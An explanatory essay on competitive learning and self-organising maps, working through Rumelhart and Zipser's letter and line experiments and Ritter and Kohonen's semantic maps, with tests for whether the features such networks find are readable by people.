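# Can people read the features that competitive-learning networks find without labels?

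## How units compete, and what it means to read a feature

Competitive learning is a way of training an artificial neural network without labels. Each unit in the network has a list of numbers, its weights, one for each value in the input. Its response is the sum of the input values, each multiplied by its weight. The units compete to respond to each input. The unit with the strongest response wins, and its weights move a little towards that input. After many rounds, different units respond to different sorts of input, and the network has sorted its data into groups that nobody named in advance.

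A feature is the property of the input that a unit's response signals. People who use these networks often want to read the features, for example to say that one unit responds to the letter B and another to vowels. A feature is readable if a person can state a concept that predicts when the unit responds. Finding a concept that seems to fit is not enough, because almost any group of things suggests some concept to a person who looks at it for long enough.

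Christoph von der Malsburg published an early competitive model in 1973, and Stephen Grossberg published a very similar one in 1976. *Competitive Learning*, a teaching chapter from Stanford University, credits Grossberg with the simple version described below, though other writers credit von der Malsburg with its learning rule. Teuvo Kohonen added a grid of neighbouring units in 1982, in a model that *Self-organizing Feature Map* traces to 1976 work by Willshaw and von der Malsburg.

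### Learning with and without targets

In supervised learning, every training input comes with a target, the answer that the network should give. If a photograph is labelled "dog", the training procedure changes the weights to shrink the difference between the network's output and that label. In unsupervised learning there are no targets. Mehlig (2019) explains in *Artificial Neural Networks*, lecture notes from the University of Gothenburg, that the network therefore gets no feedback on whether it has learnt correctly. It has to find some relevant way of organising the inputs, which it can do only if they contain redundancy.

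Redundancy means that some parts of an input predict other parts. Suppose four input lines record whether a piece of fruit is red, round, yellow and long. If the fruit are all cherries and bananas, red and round go together and so do yellow and long, and a network can find these patterns. If a separate coin toss set each line, all sixteen combinations would be equally common. A competitive network would still divide them up, since some unit always wins, but a person would learn very little about the data from the division.

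### One step of competitive learning

A pool is a set of competing units that all receive the same input lines. The units start with slightly different random weights, because units with identical weights would always tie. At each learning step, the program presents an input and computes every unit's response. The unit with the largest response wins. Its output becomes 1, the outputs of the others become 0, and only the winner's weights change.

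In the input 1100, the first two lines are on and the last two are off. Unit A has a weight of 0.25 on each of its four lines. Unit B has weights of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40. A's response is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 and B's is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so A wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the learning rule removes a fifth of the weight from each of A's lines, leaving 0.20 on each. It then divides the 0.20 it removed equally between the two active lines, so A's new weights are 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20.

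If the same input keeps coming back, A's weights go on shifting in the same direction by smaller and smaller amounts:

| Wins on 1100 | Weight on each active line | Weight on each inactive line | Response to 1100 | Response to 0011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

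Unit A's weights always add up to 1, so whatever A gains on one kind of input it loses on another, which leaves 0011 for unit B. The plain Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, has no such limit. It adds a multiple of each input to the weights, and Mehlig notes that they usually keep growing and never settle. If competing units learned this way, one that got ahead early could grow until it won every input.

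There is a shorter way to write the update. Scale the input so that its values also add up to 1, which turns 1100 into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), and call it x. Call the winner's weights w and the learning rate η. Then

change in w = η (x − w)

This gives 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.05 on the first line and 0.2 × (0 − 0.25) = −0.05 on the third, the same as before.

The input and each unit's weights are lists of four numbers, so each list is a point in four-dimensional space, and the formula moves the winner's point a fifth of the way towards the input's point. If all the input points are the same distance from the origin, and all the weight points are too, the unit with the largest response is also the one nearest to the input. In the scheme above, this match is only approximate, because weights that add up to 1 are only roughly the same distance from the origin. A unit whose weights start far from every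 input may never win and so never learn. Designers have several remedies for these "dead units", such as starting the weights at actual inputs.

### Where the weights settle, and the link with k-means

A unit's weights stop drifting when the pulls from the inputs it wins cancel out. Setting the average change to zero in the formula above makes w equal to the average of those inputs. If a unit wins 1100 three times for every time it wins 1010, its weights settle around (0.5, 0.375, 0.125, 0). Since every input here has two active lines, doubling a weight gives how often its line was on among the inputs the unit won. The first line was on in all of them, the second in three quarters, the third in one quarter and the fourth in none.

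This is why people look at the weights first when they want to know what a unit has learnt. The weights are the unit's prototype, an average of the inputs it wins, and need not resemble any one of them. If a unit won 1100 and 0011 equally often, all four of its weights would be 0.25, and neither pattern would be visible in them.

K-means clustering, a standard statistical method for finding groups in data, arrives at averages in the same way. The user picks a number of groups, k, and places k centres among the data. The procedure assigns every data point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the points and their centres. Mehlig writes the same quantity for competitive learning, with the winner's weights in place of the nearest centre, and shows that gradient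 descent on it gives the competitive rule, summed over the inputs. Simple competitive learning is in effect k-means done one input at a time, except that it moves the winner's weights a small step towards each input instead of moving a centre straight to the average.

Competitive learning also shares a weakness of k-means, in that the answer need not be unique. If four inputs sit at the corners of a square and the pool has two units, one run may end with a unit for the left-hand pair and a unit for the right-hand pair, and another with a unit for the top pair and a unit for the bottom pair. The two networks have exactly the same error but have picked out different properties of the same data. Only the starting weights and the order of the inputs decided which. Programmers control both with a seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run.

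### The self-organising map

In the simple rule, the units have no positions relative to one another, so unit 7 is no closer to unit 8 than to unit 80. Kohonen's self-organising map changes this by placing the units on a grid. Kohonen and Honkela (2007), in *Kohonen network*, describe the result as an ordered mapping of data items onto a regular, usually two-dimensional grid, where each item goes to the grid point whose stored model is most similar to it. People use such maps to look at data with too many dimensions to plot.

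The winner is still the unit nearest to the input. The difference is that the winner's neighbours on the grid also move:

change in w = η Λ (x − w), with Λ = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance on the grid between a unit and the winner, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. For the winner, d is 0 and Λ is 1, so it moves as before. With σ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.2, the winner moves 20% of the way to the input, a unit one step away moves about 12%, a unit two steps away a little under 3%, and a unit three steps away hardly moves.

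Neighbouring units in the map end up responding to similar inputs because of where their weights settle. In the simple rule, each unit's weights become the average of the inputs it wins. In the map, they become a weighted average of all the inputs, and an input counts more the nearer its winner is to the unit on the grid. Two adjacent units are almost the same distance from every winner, so if σ is large, their averages mix the same inputs in almost the same proportions and their weights end up close together. Vaidya, Mali and colleagues (2024), in *Neuro-Mimetic Task-Free Unsupervised Online Learning with Continual Self-Organizing Maps*, call this a soft clustering, in contrast with k-means.

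A wide neighbourhood helps put the units in order but also crowds them towards the middle of the data. Training therefore usually starts with a large σ and then shrinks it so that the units can spread out. *Competitive Learning* illustrates this with a grid of 5 by 5 units and 1,000 inputs drawn from two separate clumps. After 250 inputs, the grid is squashed between the clumps but already roughly in order. After 1,000, the units have gathered in the middle of each clump, with few in the gap.

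Distance and area on such a map can both mislead. Dennis (1997), in *The Self Organizing Map*, writes that the more dissimilar two groups of inputs are, the further apart they will lie on the map. That is a fair rough guide, but in the two-clump example, adjacent units on either side of the gap are one grid step apart and yet respond to very different inputs. As for area, Mehlig derives that in a one-dimensional map with very many units, the density of units is proportional to the density of inputs raised to the power 2/3. Where the inputs are eight times as dense, the units are only four times as dense, so common inputs get less of the map than their share of the data.

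### Five tests of a readable feature

When someone looks at a trained unit and proposes a concept for it, there are five ways to check the proposal.

1. Appearance: the unit's prototype looks like something that a person recognises.
2. Category match: the inputs that the unit wins belong mostly to one category that people had already labelled.
3. Prediction: a person who has only the proposed concept can say which new inputs the unit will respond to.
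4. Recurrence: the same feature comes back in a second training run with a different seed.
5. Intervention: switching the unit on or off changes what the whole system does in the way that the concept implies.

Prediction is the only direct test of whether a feature meets the definition of readable. Most proposed interpretations come from how a feature looks, which is weak evidence because the person judging the resemblance usually hoped to find it.

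Category match measures a unit's purity, the share of its inputs that belong to its most common labelled category. The labels play no part in training. Vaidya and colleagues, for instance, trained their maps on labelled image collections but used the labels only to evaluate the result. Purity has to be compared with a baseline, because if 90% of the data are cats, a unit that wins inputs at random will be about 90% pure. Purity also tends to rise as the designer adds units, and it reaches a meaningless 100% when there is one unit for every input. It can also only confirm concepts that somebody has already labelled.

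Prediction needs a baseline too. If a unit in a pool of a hundred wins 1% of the inputs, a person who always answers "no response" will be right 99% of the time. A fair trial includes many inputs that the unit responds to, along with some near misses.

Whether a feature recurs across runs with different starting weights shows whether the data and settings reliably produce it or whether it depended on those weights. Unit numbers don't correspond between runs, so units have to be matched by their weights or by the inputs they win. Intervention requires a later stage that uses the unit's output. A pool on its own only selects a winner, so there is no further behaviour to change. The test is most useful when the units are part of a larger system, such as one that produces speech or text.

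The fruit network shows that a unit can pass on appearance, category match and recurrence, yet fail on prediction for the concept those results seemed to support. Cherries are 1100 (red and round) and bananas are 0011 (yellow and long). With two units, the one that puts more weight than its rival on red and round must put less on yellow and long, so barring an exact tie, one unit takes all the cherries and the other takes all the bananas, whatever the seed. The cherry unit ends up with weights near (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). Its prototype looks like a cherry, its purity is 100%, and it comes back in every run. A person who reads it as "cherry" would predict that it loses on a tomato, which is also 1100, and on a white golf ball, which is 0100. The unit wins on both, as "red or round" would have predicted.

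Part of the trouble is that a unit wins by matching the input better than the other units do, even if the match is poor. The golf ball is not much like a cherry, but it is even less like a banana, and some unit has to win, so the cherry unit does. A unit's response therefore depends on the other units' weights as well as its own, but its prototype shows only its own weights.

A readable feature may not recur when the network is trained again. In the square of four inputs, "on the left" predicts a unit's responses perfectly within one run, but the next run may have no such unit. Exercises in *Competitive Learning* show something similar on less tidy data. Two units learn from 27 invented members of two gangs, the Jets and the Sharks, described by gang, age, education, marital status and occupation. Each member switches on five input lines, each with a value of 0.2. Usually one unit ends with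 about 0.2 of its weight on the Jets line and none on the Sharks line, and the other unit shows the reverse. Because a unit's weights are averages of the inputs it wins, nearly every member the first unit wins is a Jet. Students are also asked to restart the program until the weights settle into a rather different pattern, which may take several tries, and then to work out what principle now divides the members. A unit in one of those unusual runs would score badly for purity against the gang labels, but it might still be perfectly readable under another concept.

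### What the designer still chooses

Even without labels, the designer influences what a network learns by choosing the training data and how often each kind appears, because common inputs change the weights more often. The order of the data also matters. Vaidya and colleagues found that an ordinary self-organising map forgot a good deal when they trained it on image classes one after another.

The coding of the inputs is a second choice that is easy to overlook. In the gang data, each age band has its own line, so members in their twenties, thirties and forties are all equally different in age. A single line holding the age in years would have put the thirties between the other two. The exercises also include a version without the two gang lines, so that a unit could match the gangs only through other traits their members share.

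The winner also depends on how the network measures similarity. Suppose one unit has weights (1, 0), another has weights (3, 1), and the input is (1, 0). The first unit wins if the network chooses the nearest unit, because its weights match the input exactly, but the second wins if the network chooses the largest response, which is 3 compared with 1. The two measures agree only when the designer has put inputs and weights on a common scale.

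The number of units limits how many groups can appear, however many kinds of thing the data contain. With a single winner, each input signals exactly one feature per pool, while networks with several winners, including those that researchers now apply to language models, let one input signal many features at once. A self-organising map adds two more settings, the shape of the grid and the width of the neighbourhood. The learning rate also has some effect on the groups, and the gang exercises suggest cutting it from 0.05 to perhaps 0.02 to reach an unusual grouping sooner.

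None of these choices specifies a category, which is the appeal of training without targets. A designer who trains with targets gets only the listed categories and has to pay for the labels. Without targets, the designer imposes fewer categories, and the network may find a division that nobody had thought to list. The drawback is that the designer cannot specify which categories appear. Someone who wants medical scans grouped by disease may get them grouped by the machine that took them, if that is the larger difference in the data, and the competitive rule provides no way to correct this. The designer can only recode the inputs, change the data or the measure of similarity, and train again, and each of these changes puts back some of the designer's own judgement. *Competitive Learning* acknowledges this when it describes such networks as finding features from the inputs together with "some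 a priori notion of what is important". Mathematicians have since proved limits on how far any method can do without such a notion.

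## Letters, words and lines: the experiments of Rumelhart and Zipser

Rumelhart and Zipser (1986) report a series of small experiments in *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning*, a chapter first published as a journal article in 1985. The inputs were pairs of neighbouring points, letters and straight lines, all drawn as points on a grid. They designed the data themselves, so they knew its structure and could compare it with what the units responded to. They also reported the experiments that failed.

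Rumelhart and Zipser saw a forerunner in Frank Rosenblatt, who in the 1950s tried to get his perceptron, an early learning machine, to divide patterns into two classes without labels. His first rule raised the weights on the active lines of every pattern that the machine put in one class, and lowered them for the other class. Every pattern eventually ended up in the same class, because nothing limited how far the weights could grow. When he changed the rule so that raising the weights on some lines lowered them on others, the machine settled on two roughly equal classes. Rosenblatt announced a machine "capable of having original ideas", but its classes depended more on a pattern's position on the machine's retina than on its shape.

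### What a settled weight measures

A unit's weights settle at the average of the inputs it wins. Rumelhart and Zipser worked out what that average means when each input line is either on or off.

Take one unit and one of its input lines. Let pₖ be the probability that the program presents input k. Let vₖ be 1 if the unit wins that input and 0 if it loses, and let cₖ be 1 if the line is on in that input and 0 if it is off. Suppose that every input has n active lines. The unit learns only when it wins, so the average change in its weight w on this line is

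average change in w = η Σ pₖ vₖ (cₖ/n − w)

where the sum runs over all the inputs. The weight stops drifting when the average change is zero, which gives

w = (1/n) × (Σ pₖ vₖ cₖ) / (Σ pₖ vₖ)

The lower sum is the probability that the unit wins. The upper sum is the probability that the unit wins and the line is on. Dividing the upper sum by the lower one gives a conditional probability, so

w = (1/n) × P(line on, given that the unit wins)

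This result lets people read the weights, because multiplying any weight by n gives how often its line is on when the unit wins. No weight is negative, so none cancels another. If the inputs have different numbers of active lines, the frequencies are only approximate.

To tell what a unit is selective for, a reader has to compare its weight on each line with the other units' weights on the same line. A large weight is not enough by itself, because every unit ends up with the same large weight on a line that is on in every input, and that line helps none of them to win. Each weight also reflects only how often one line is on when the unit wins, so the weights don't show which lines come on together.

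The same algebra shows that, at equilibrium, the unit's response to any input equals the average share of active lines that the input has in common with the inputs the unit wins. Similarity in this network therefore depends only on shared active lines, which explains both the successes and the failures below.

Many ways of dividing up the inputs can satisfy these equations. To compare them, Rumelhart and Zipser looked at how far the winning unit's response exceeds those of the other units. When this lead is large on average, a chance run of inputs is less likely to change which unit wins a given input, so the network should spend more time in that arrangement.

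### Pairs of neighbouring points

The first experiments had 16 input lines, each standing for a point on a 4 by 4 grid. Every input switched on two adjacent points, which allows 24 different inputs. If the researchers had used all 120 possible pairs of points, there would have been no structure to find.

Two units began with random weights. After 400 presentations, one had the larger weights on one half of the grid and the other had the larger weights on the other half. The border was usually vertical or horizontal and rarely diagonal. Nothing in the network specified how the 16 lines were arranged in the grid. The data reflected the arrangement only through which lines came on together.

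Rumelhart and Zipser showed mathematically why the halves are compact. For inputs like these, the most stable division minimizes the sum of B/N over all the units, where N is the number of inputs that a unit wins and B is the number of overlaps between those inputs and inputs won by other units. With two units, B is the same for both and the two values of N add up to a fixed total, so the sum is smallest when the border is short and the two shares are equal. A straight border through the middle of the grid separates the two points of 4 of the 24 pairs. A diagonal border separates 6, which is consistent with the rarity of diagonals. The derivation assumes that every pair overlaps with the same number of others, which is not true at the edges of the grid. However, the results were essentially the same on a torus, a grid that has no edges because its opposite sides are joined.

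As with the four inputs at the corners of a square, a unit that a person could read as "left half" in one run may have no counterpart in the next, and only the tendency to form compact halves recurs.

The network divided the inputs less tidily with four units. After 4,000 presentations, three units had each taken a compact square region, and the fourth had taken two regions that did not touch. This arrangement was relatively stable, though not quite the best by the researchers' own measure. A person could describe one of the square regions with a concept such as "top left corner". For the fourth unit, they would have to say "here or over there", because its two regions have nothing in common except that no other unit won them.

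In another experiment, the points formed a three-dimensional grid, and two units tended to divide it with a plane at right angles to one of the axes. Three such planes are equally good, so several pools that start from different weights can settle on different planes and together locate an input more precisely than any one of them could. Pools may also settle on the same plane. Rumelhart and Zipser mention a version in which pools repel each other to prevent this, but they did not pursue it.

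### Remedies for units that never win

The letter experiments used a grid of 7 rows by 14 columns, with room for two letters side by side. Letters fill little of the grid, and many points never come on. A unit that happens to start with most of its weight on those points may become a dead unit. Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies for this problem.

In leaky learning, the losing units also move towards each input, at a rate the researchers set at about a tenth of the winner's. A dead unit slowly drifts to where the inputs are and begins to win some of them. The other remedy gives each unit an adjustable threshold, an idea the researchers took from 1982 work by Bienenstock, Cooper and Munro. The unit with the largest response above its own threshold wins. A unit's threshold falls with each loss and rises with each win, so a unit that keeps losing becomes increasingly sensitive. Course slides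 from Harvey Mudd College describe much the same remedy, in which a unit's negative bias grows each time it wins.

The two remedies, adjustable thresholds and leaky learning, gave similar results in the letter experiments, but both can affect what the weights mean. Rumelhart and Zipser warned that adjustable thresholds are hard to analyse and may distort the competition. They thought that leaky learning leaves the equilibrium result intact if the losers' learning rate is small enough. The rate must be smaller for units that win less often. If it is a tenth of the winner's rate, a unit that wins half of the inputs settles at a mixture of about 91% the average of the inputs it wins and 9% the average of those it loses. For a unit that wins a quarter of the inputs, the mixture is about 77% to 23%. In a pool of a hundred units that win equally often, the inputs that a unit loses would make up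 about 91% of its mixture.

Chin (1993) had less success with leaky learning in *A Connectionist Approach to Acquiring Semantic Knowledge Using Competitive Learning*, a master's thesis at Simon Fraser University. Chin wanted a network with a separate output unit for each of 15 words. In early trials, one output unit often captured several input patterns while up to half of the units responded to nothing. Leaky learning did not fix this, and it could make the network less stable because a losing unit could slowly take over another unit's role.

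The solution was to scale every unit's weight vector to the same length, whereas the 1985 rule gives every unit's weights the same sum. Vectors whose weights add up to 1 can still differ in length. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) is about 1.4 times as long as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). As a result, the unit whose weights are nearest the input does not always win under the 1985 rule. Chin also kept leaky learning between the layers of the final network.

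### Letters and words

Rumelhart and James McClelland had already built a model of how people recognise words, and had put in by hand the units that detect a particular letter in a particular position. The letter experiments were meant to find out whether competitive learning could produce such units.

The first data set had four inputs: AA, AB, BA and BB. In some runs with two units, one unit won AA and AB and the other won BA and BB, so the pool signalled the first letter. In other runs, the pool signalled the second letter. The equilibrium result predicts the weights. If the four inputs are equally common and all have the same number of points, a pool that has settled on the first letter should show these frequencies:

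| Points on the grid | How often on when the AA and AB unit wins | How often on when the BA and BB unit wins |
|---|---|---|
| First position, only in A | 1 | 0 |
| First position, only in B | 0 | 1 |
| First position, in both letters | 1 | 1 |
| Second position, only in A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second position, only in B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second position, in both letters | 1 | 1 |
| In neither letter | 0 | 0 |

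The first unit's prototype is a clear A followed by an A and a B on top of each other. The other unit has exactly the same weights in the second position, so the points there have no effect on which unit wins. Someone who saw only the first unit's prototype might think the second position mattered, since the unit has plenty of weight there.

A two-unit pool could not have settled on "both letters the same". In both positions, a unit that won AA and BB would have frequencies of 0.5 on the points that only one letter uses and 1 on the shared points. A unit that won AB and BA would have the same frequencies, so neither could reliably beat the other. The concept is clear to a person, but it depends on how the two positions combine, and a single layer of these units adds up the points one by one.

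With four units, each unit came to win one of the four inputs. Rumelhart and Zipser called these units word detectors. They suggested that a pool will detect words if it has about as many units as there are words, letters if it has about as many units as there are letters in a position, and parts of letters if it has far fewer.

Rumelhart and Zipser next varied the number of letters, using the inputs AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC and BD. Pools of two units always signalled the first letter, which had two possible values, and pools of four always signalled the second, which had four. These groupings recurred from run to run, unlike those in the first experiment. A likely reason is that they give the winning unit a larger lead over its rivals in overlap with the input. Suppose for simplicity that different letters have no points in common. When two units divide the inputs by first letter, the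 winner's average overlap with an input is 0.50 higher than its rival's. The lead would be only 0.25 if one unit took the inputs ending in A or B and the other took those ending in C or D. Four units that divide the inputs by second letter also have a lead of 0.50 over the nearest rival, against 0.25 if they paired AA with AB, AC with AD, and so on.

The data thus contained two equally real groupings, one by first letter and one by second letter. By setting the number of units, the designer had in effect chosen which one the network found, although nobody had labelled either.

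In another experiment, one of the letters A, B, S and E appeared alone in the first position. In the font the researchers used, A resembles E and B resembles S. One of two units won A and E, and the other won B and S. Each unit had its largest weights on the points that its two letters share.

This result would be easy to misread because A and E are also the two vowels in the set, and B and S are the two consonants. Someone checking the units against phonetic labels would find both 100% pure and might conclude that the network had found vowels, but it had no information about sound. Testing it on a consonant shaped like an A, such as H, could help to separate an explanation based on vowels from one based on shape. Rumelhart and Zipser did not claim to have found vowels, but they reported no trials with letters outside the training set. Their evidence for calling a unit a letter or word detector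 is that it sorted its own training inputs correctly. This shows a category match, but it is weak evidence of how well the concept would predict the unit's response to new letters.

### Why the units could not tell horizontal from vertical

The line experiments used a grid of 6 rows and 6 columns. Each input switched on one complete row or column, so there were twelve inputs. The researchers wanted to see whether the units would find features that help tell horizontal lines from vertical ones, a task that a single-layer perceptron cannot do.

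Two competing units cannot directly separate horizontal lines from vertical ones either. The six horizontal lines together cover each point of the grid exactly once, so a unit's responses to them add up to its total weight, which is 1. If one unit responded more strongly than the other to all six, its total would be larger, but both totals must be 1.

Rumelhart and Zipser hoped to get around this by using two pools of units. One pool might divide the vertical lines between its two units and have no consistent winner for horizontal lines, while the other pool did the reverse. A further layer could then combine the two pools to work out the orientation. Instead, each unit typically won for three horizontal and three vertical lines. A win by such a unit doesn't indicate a line's orientation, because half of its wins are for horizontal lines and half for vertical, as in the data as a whole.

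This happens because overlap is the network's only measure of similarity. Each line has six points, and a horizontal line shares one point with each vertical line and none with any other horizontal. By this measure, a line is more similar to the lines that cross it than to those parallel to it.

When each unit has three horizontal and three vertical lines, the winner's response to any line is 0.25 and the other unit's is about 0.08. If one unit had all the horizontals and the other all the verticals, both would respond to every line with about 0.17, and every competition would be a tie. The arrangement the researchers had hoped for would give a clear winner for only half of the lines.

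The learning procedure worked as it should in this experiment. It found a stable division with a clear winner for every input, as it had with the neighbouring points. Overlap between those points followed their nearness on the grid, a property people care about. In this experiment people cared about orientation, but overlap linked lines of different orientations. A person could still describe one of the units accurately by listing its six lines, but the list would not help distinguish orientations.

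### Steering the groups through the data

Rumelhart and Zipser had already found a way to make a network group inputs against their natural similarity. In the letter experiments, they trained two units on the letter pairs AA, BA, SB and EB. Among the first letters, A looks like E and B looks like S. But the second letter is always A after A or B, and always B after S or E, so it acts as a cue to group A with B and S with E.

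One unit won AA and BA, and the other won SB and EB. Rumelhart and Zipser then presented the first letter alone. The units still put A with B and S with E, a grouping the researchers call "unnatural".

The grouping can survive because each unit's weights in the first position are an average of its two letters. Suppose that A shares 80% of its points with E and 50% with B and with S. When A appears alone, its average overlap with the first unit's letters, A and B, is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Its average overlap with the second unit's letters, S and E, is (0.5 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.65. A goes to the first unit because that unit's average includes A itself, which outweighs A's resemblance to E.

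Rumelhart and Zipser concluded that a person can control what an unsupervised network learns by controlling the statistics of its inputs. They described the second letter as "a kind of teaching stimulus" and compared its use with a method for training pigeons to peck a key of a certain colour. The trainer pairs the colour with a situation where other factors already determine whether the pigeon pecks.

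They applied the same idea to the lines by widening the grid to 12 columns. The right half showed any of the twelve lines, as before. The left half showed a cue, which was always the top row when the line on the right was horizontal and the leftmost column when it was vertical. Two inputs with the same orientation now share half of their points, because they have the same cue, while a horizontal and a vertical input share only a sixth.

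With two units, one unit won all the horizontals and the other won all the verticals. When the researchers took the cue away, the units responded at random, because they had learnt only to tell the cues apart. With the letters, an average of A and B looks different from an average of S and E. But the average of all six horizontal lines is an even grey over the whole right half, and so is the average of all six vertical lines.

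Pools of four units did better. Two units divided the horizontal lines between them, three each, and the other two divided the vertical lines the same way. This division persisted after the cue was removed. An average of three rows is not uniform across the grid, because half of the rows are empty. Without the cue, a horizontal line has an average overlap of a third with the lines of its own unit, a sixth with those of either vertical unit, and zero with those of the other horizontal unit, so its own unit wins clearly.

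Each of the four units stands for three particular lines of the same orientation, so none stands for "horizontal" in general. To get a single unit for each orientation, Rumelhart and Zipser trained a network with two pools of four units in its second layer and one pool of two in its third. Any horizontal line activates one horizontal unit in each pool of four, so the third layer always receives input from a pair of active units, much like the pairs of neighbouring points in the first experiments.

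The two pools of four units generally divided the lines differently. In the chapter's example, the top and bottom rows activate the same unit in one pool but different units in the other. Shared units like this link the horizontal lines to one another, whereas a horizontal and a vertical line never share a unit. One unit in the third layer came to respond to all the horizontals and the other to all the verticals, and they continued to do so after the researchers removed the cue. If both pools had divided the lines in the same way, nothing would have linked three of the rows to the other three, and the third layer could have put one group of three with some of the verticals.

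The control Rumelhart and Zipser describe is real, but in the line experiment it came close to supplying labels. The cue has two forms, one for each orientation, so it carries the same information as a label. Unlike a target in supervised learning, though, the cue is just more input, and a network can satisfy the learning rule by responding to the cue alone, as the two-unit pool did.

Rumelhart and Zipser noticed the failure because they already knew which distinction they wanted. They then changed the number of units and added a layer until they got it. Someone exploring data with unknown categories can't check the result this way. A cue that happens to be in the data would influence the groups in the same way, without anyone intending it.

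Chin used the method on a larger problem, learning which words go with which things. The network received invented sentences of two or three words, drawn from 204 possible sentences. Each came with a cue, a set of active lines for the people, objects and actions that the words refer to. The correct output unit responded in 63% of tests after training on 5,000 sentences, 84% after 10,000 and 80% after 100,000. The errors came mainly from units that stood for more than one concept. In the network trained on 10,000 sentences, one unit responded to both Mary and falling, and another to both the girl and sleeping.

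## Self-organising maps of animals, words and documents

In a self-organising map, people can read the positions of the units on the grid as well as their weights. In *Self-Organizing Semantic Maps*, Ritter and Kohonen (1989) asked whether those positions could reflect how words are related in meaning. Drawn letters resemble one another when they share points, but the words "duck" and "goose" don't resemble each other in this way, so Ritter and Kohonen gave the network each word together with a context. In their first experiment the context was a list of attributes, and in their second it was the neighbouring words in a sentence.

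### Sixteen animals

The animals were a dove, hen, duck, goose, owl, hawk, eagle, fox, dog, wolf, cat, tiger, lion, horse, zebra and cow. Ritter and Kohonen described each with 13 yes-or-no attributes that they chose by hand: small, medium, big, two legs, four legs, hair, hooves, mane, feathers, and whether the animal likes to hunt, run, fly or swim. Each animal also had an input line for its name, with a value of only 0.2. After training a grid of 10 by 10 units, they presented each name alone and wrote it on the unit that responded most strongly. The birds occupied one region, hunters such as the tiger and lion another, and the horse, zebra and cow a third.

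This order must have come from the attributes, since the names cannot have produced it. Any two animals differ by 0.2 on each of two name lines, which adds 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 to the squared distance between them. That amount is the same for every pair, so the names bring no two animals closer together than any others.

Four of those attributes (two legs, four legs, hair and feathers) record the same distinction, since every bird in the set has two legs and feathers and every mammal has four legs and hair. A bird and a mammal therefore always differ on at least four attributes, while hunting is only one. If the table had used one attribute to separate birds from mammals and several for diet, such as eating meat, having claws and stalking prey, the hawk might well have ended up beside the lion. Although the network received no category labels, the choice of attributes gave extra weight to the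 difference between birds and mammals.

Adding a frog to the map would show what its regions mean. A frog is small, has four legs, hunts and swims. It differs from the cat in two attributes (hair and swimming) and from the duck in four (two legs, four legs, feathers and hunting), so it would land nearer the cat. A person who read the cat's region as "hunting mammals" would not expect a frog there.

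In *Classifier with Hierarchical Topographical Maps as Internal Representation*, Trappenberg, Hollensen and Hartono (2014) rearranged the same animals by adding labels, using a version of the data with 16 binary attributes. On an ordinary map, the duck and the hen shared a point, and the duck was diagonally across the map from the zebra. They then made the map part of a classifier, in which the classification error determines whether a unit moves towards an input or away from it. When the labels were "carnivore" and "herbivore", the duck moved close to the zebra. Labelling the animals by speed, or as birds and non-birds, produced other arrangements.

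All of these arrangements reflect something true about the animals, but an arrangement that suits one task may not suit another. In a small test on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, Trappenberg and colleagues' classifier misclassified 0.24% of the images with a map shaped by labels and 1.5% with an ordinary map.

### Words from short sentences

Ritter and Kohonen trained their second map on sentences instead of a table of attributes. They generated 10,000 three-word sentences, such as "Mary likes meat" and "Jim speaks well", by filling templates at random from a vocabulary of 30 nouns, verbs and adverbs. Each word had a random code, which carried no information about its meaning or grammar. A word's context was the average code of the words that came just before and after it. On a grid of 15 by 15 units, the nouns, verbs and adverbs took separate regions, with smaller groups inside them.

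This result is more impressive than the animal map because no input line recorded each word's type, although the templates used to generate the sentences did. Ritter and Kohonen had sorted the vocabulary into short lists, and a template specified which list to draw from at each position. Two words from the same list appear in the same positions with the same neighbouring words, so over thousands of sentences their average contexts become almost identical. The network recovered the lists from the sentences, much as Rumelhart and Zipser's units had recovered a grouping of letters from the cue beside them.

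The method does not depend on invented templates, because real sentences also contain such patterns. For example, adverbs tend to follow verbs. The experiment can't show how clear the regions would be in ordinary text, where a word may have several meanings and many words are rare.

Words that are close together on this map are used in the same way, but they don't necessarily mean the same thing. The opposites "fast" and "slowly" tend to appear close together because they come from one list and can replace each other in every sentence, which gives them the same expected context. A person who assumed that neighbouring words were synonyms would misread such pairs.

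### How people read a trained map

Analysts usually start by labelling the units. They present inputs with known names and label the winning unit for each input with that input's name, as Ritter and Kohonen did. They leave units that win nothing blank, or give them the name of the input that activates them most. The labels show where the known items are on the map, but not what the items in a region have in common.

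The analyst can plot one input variable at a time. Each unit has one weight for "feathers", and colouring the grid by that weight shows where feathers are common. Thirteen attributes give thirteen plots, and if two plots look alike, those attributes tend to occur together in the data. Germano (1999), a tutorial on self-organising maps, has an example in which the inputs are colours, each with three values. The greens gather in the upper left corner of the map and the purples towards the lower right. A plot of the green value alone would be bright in the upper left, but it would not separate green from white. White also has a high green value, so the analyst has to read several plots together.

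Neighbouring units are evenly spaced on the grid, so a plot of the distances between their weights helps readers find borders between groups of units. Suppose five units in a row have weights of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.85 on a single variable. The distances between neighbours are 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.05, and the large value marks a border between the third and fourth units.

The borders are not always so sharp. A unit's weights are an average that includes its neighbours' inputs, so units between two groups can settle at values that no input has. The same two groups might give weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with each neighbouring pair 0.2 apart and no visible border. Counting the inputs each unit wins would reveal the gap, since the units in the middle would win few or none. In the animal map, such a unit might have a weight halfway between feathers and no feathers, a value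 that no animal in the data has.

### What a flat grid distorts

When data lie on a sphere, a self-organising map must either separate some similar inputs or fold its grid so that distant units have similar weights. A printed map of the world has the same difficulty because it has to cut the globe somewhere. If the cut runs through the Pacific, Alaska and eastern Siberia appear at opposite edges. The labels on a self-organising map do not show the reader that two far corners belong together.

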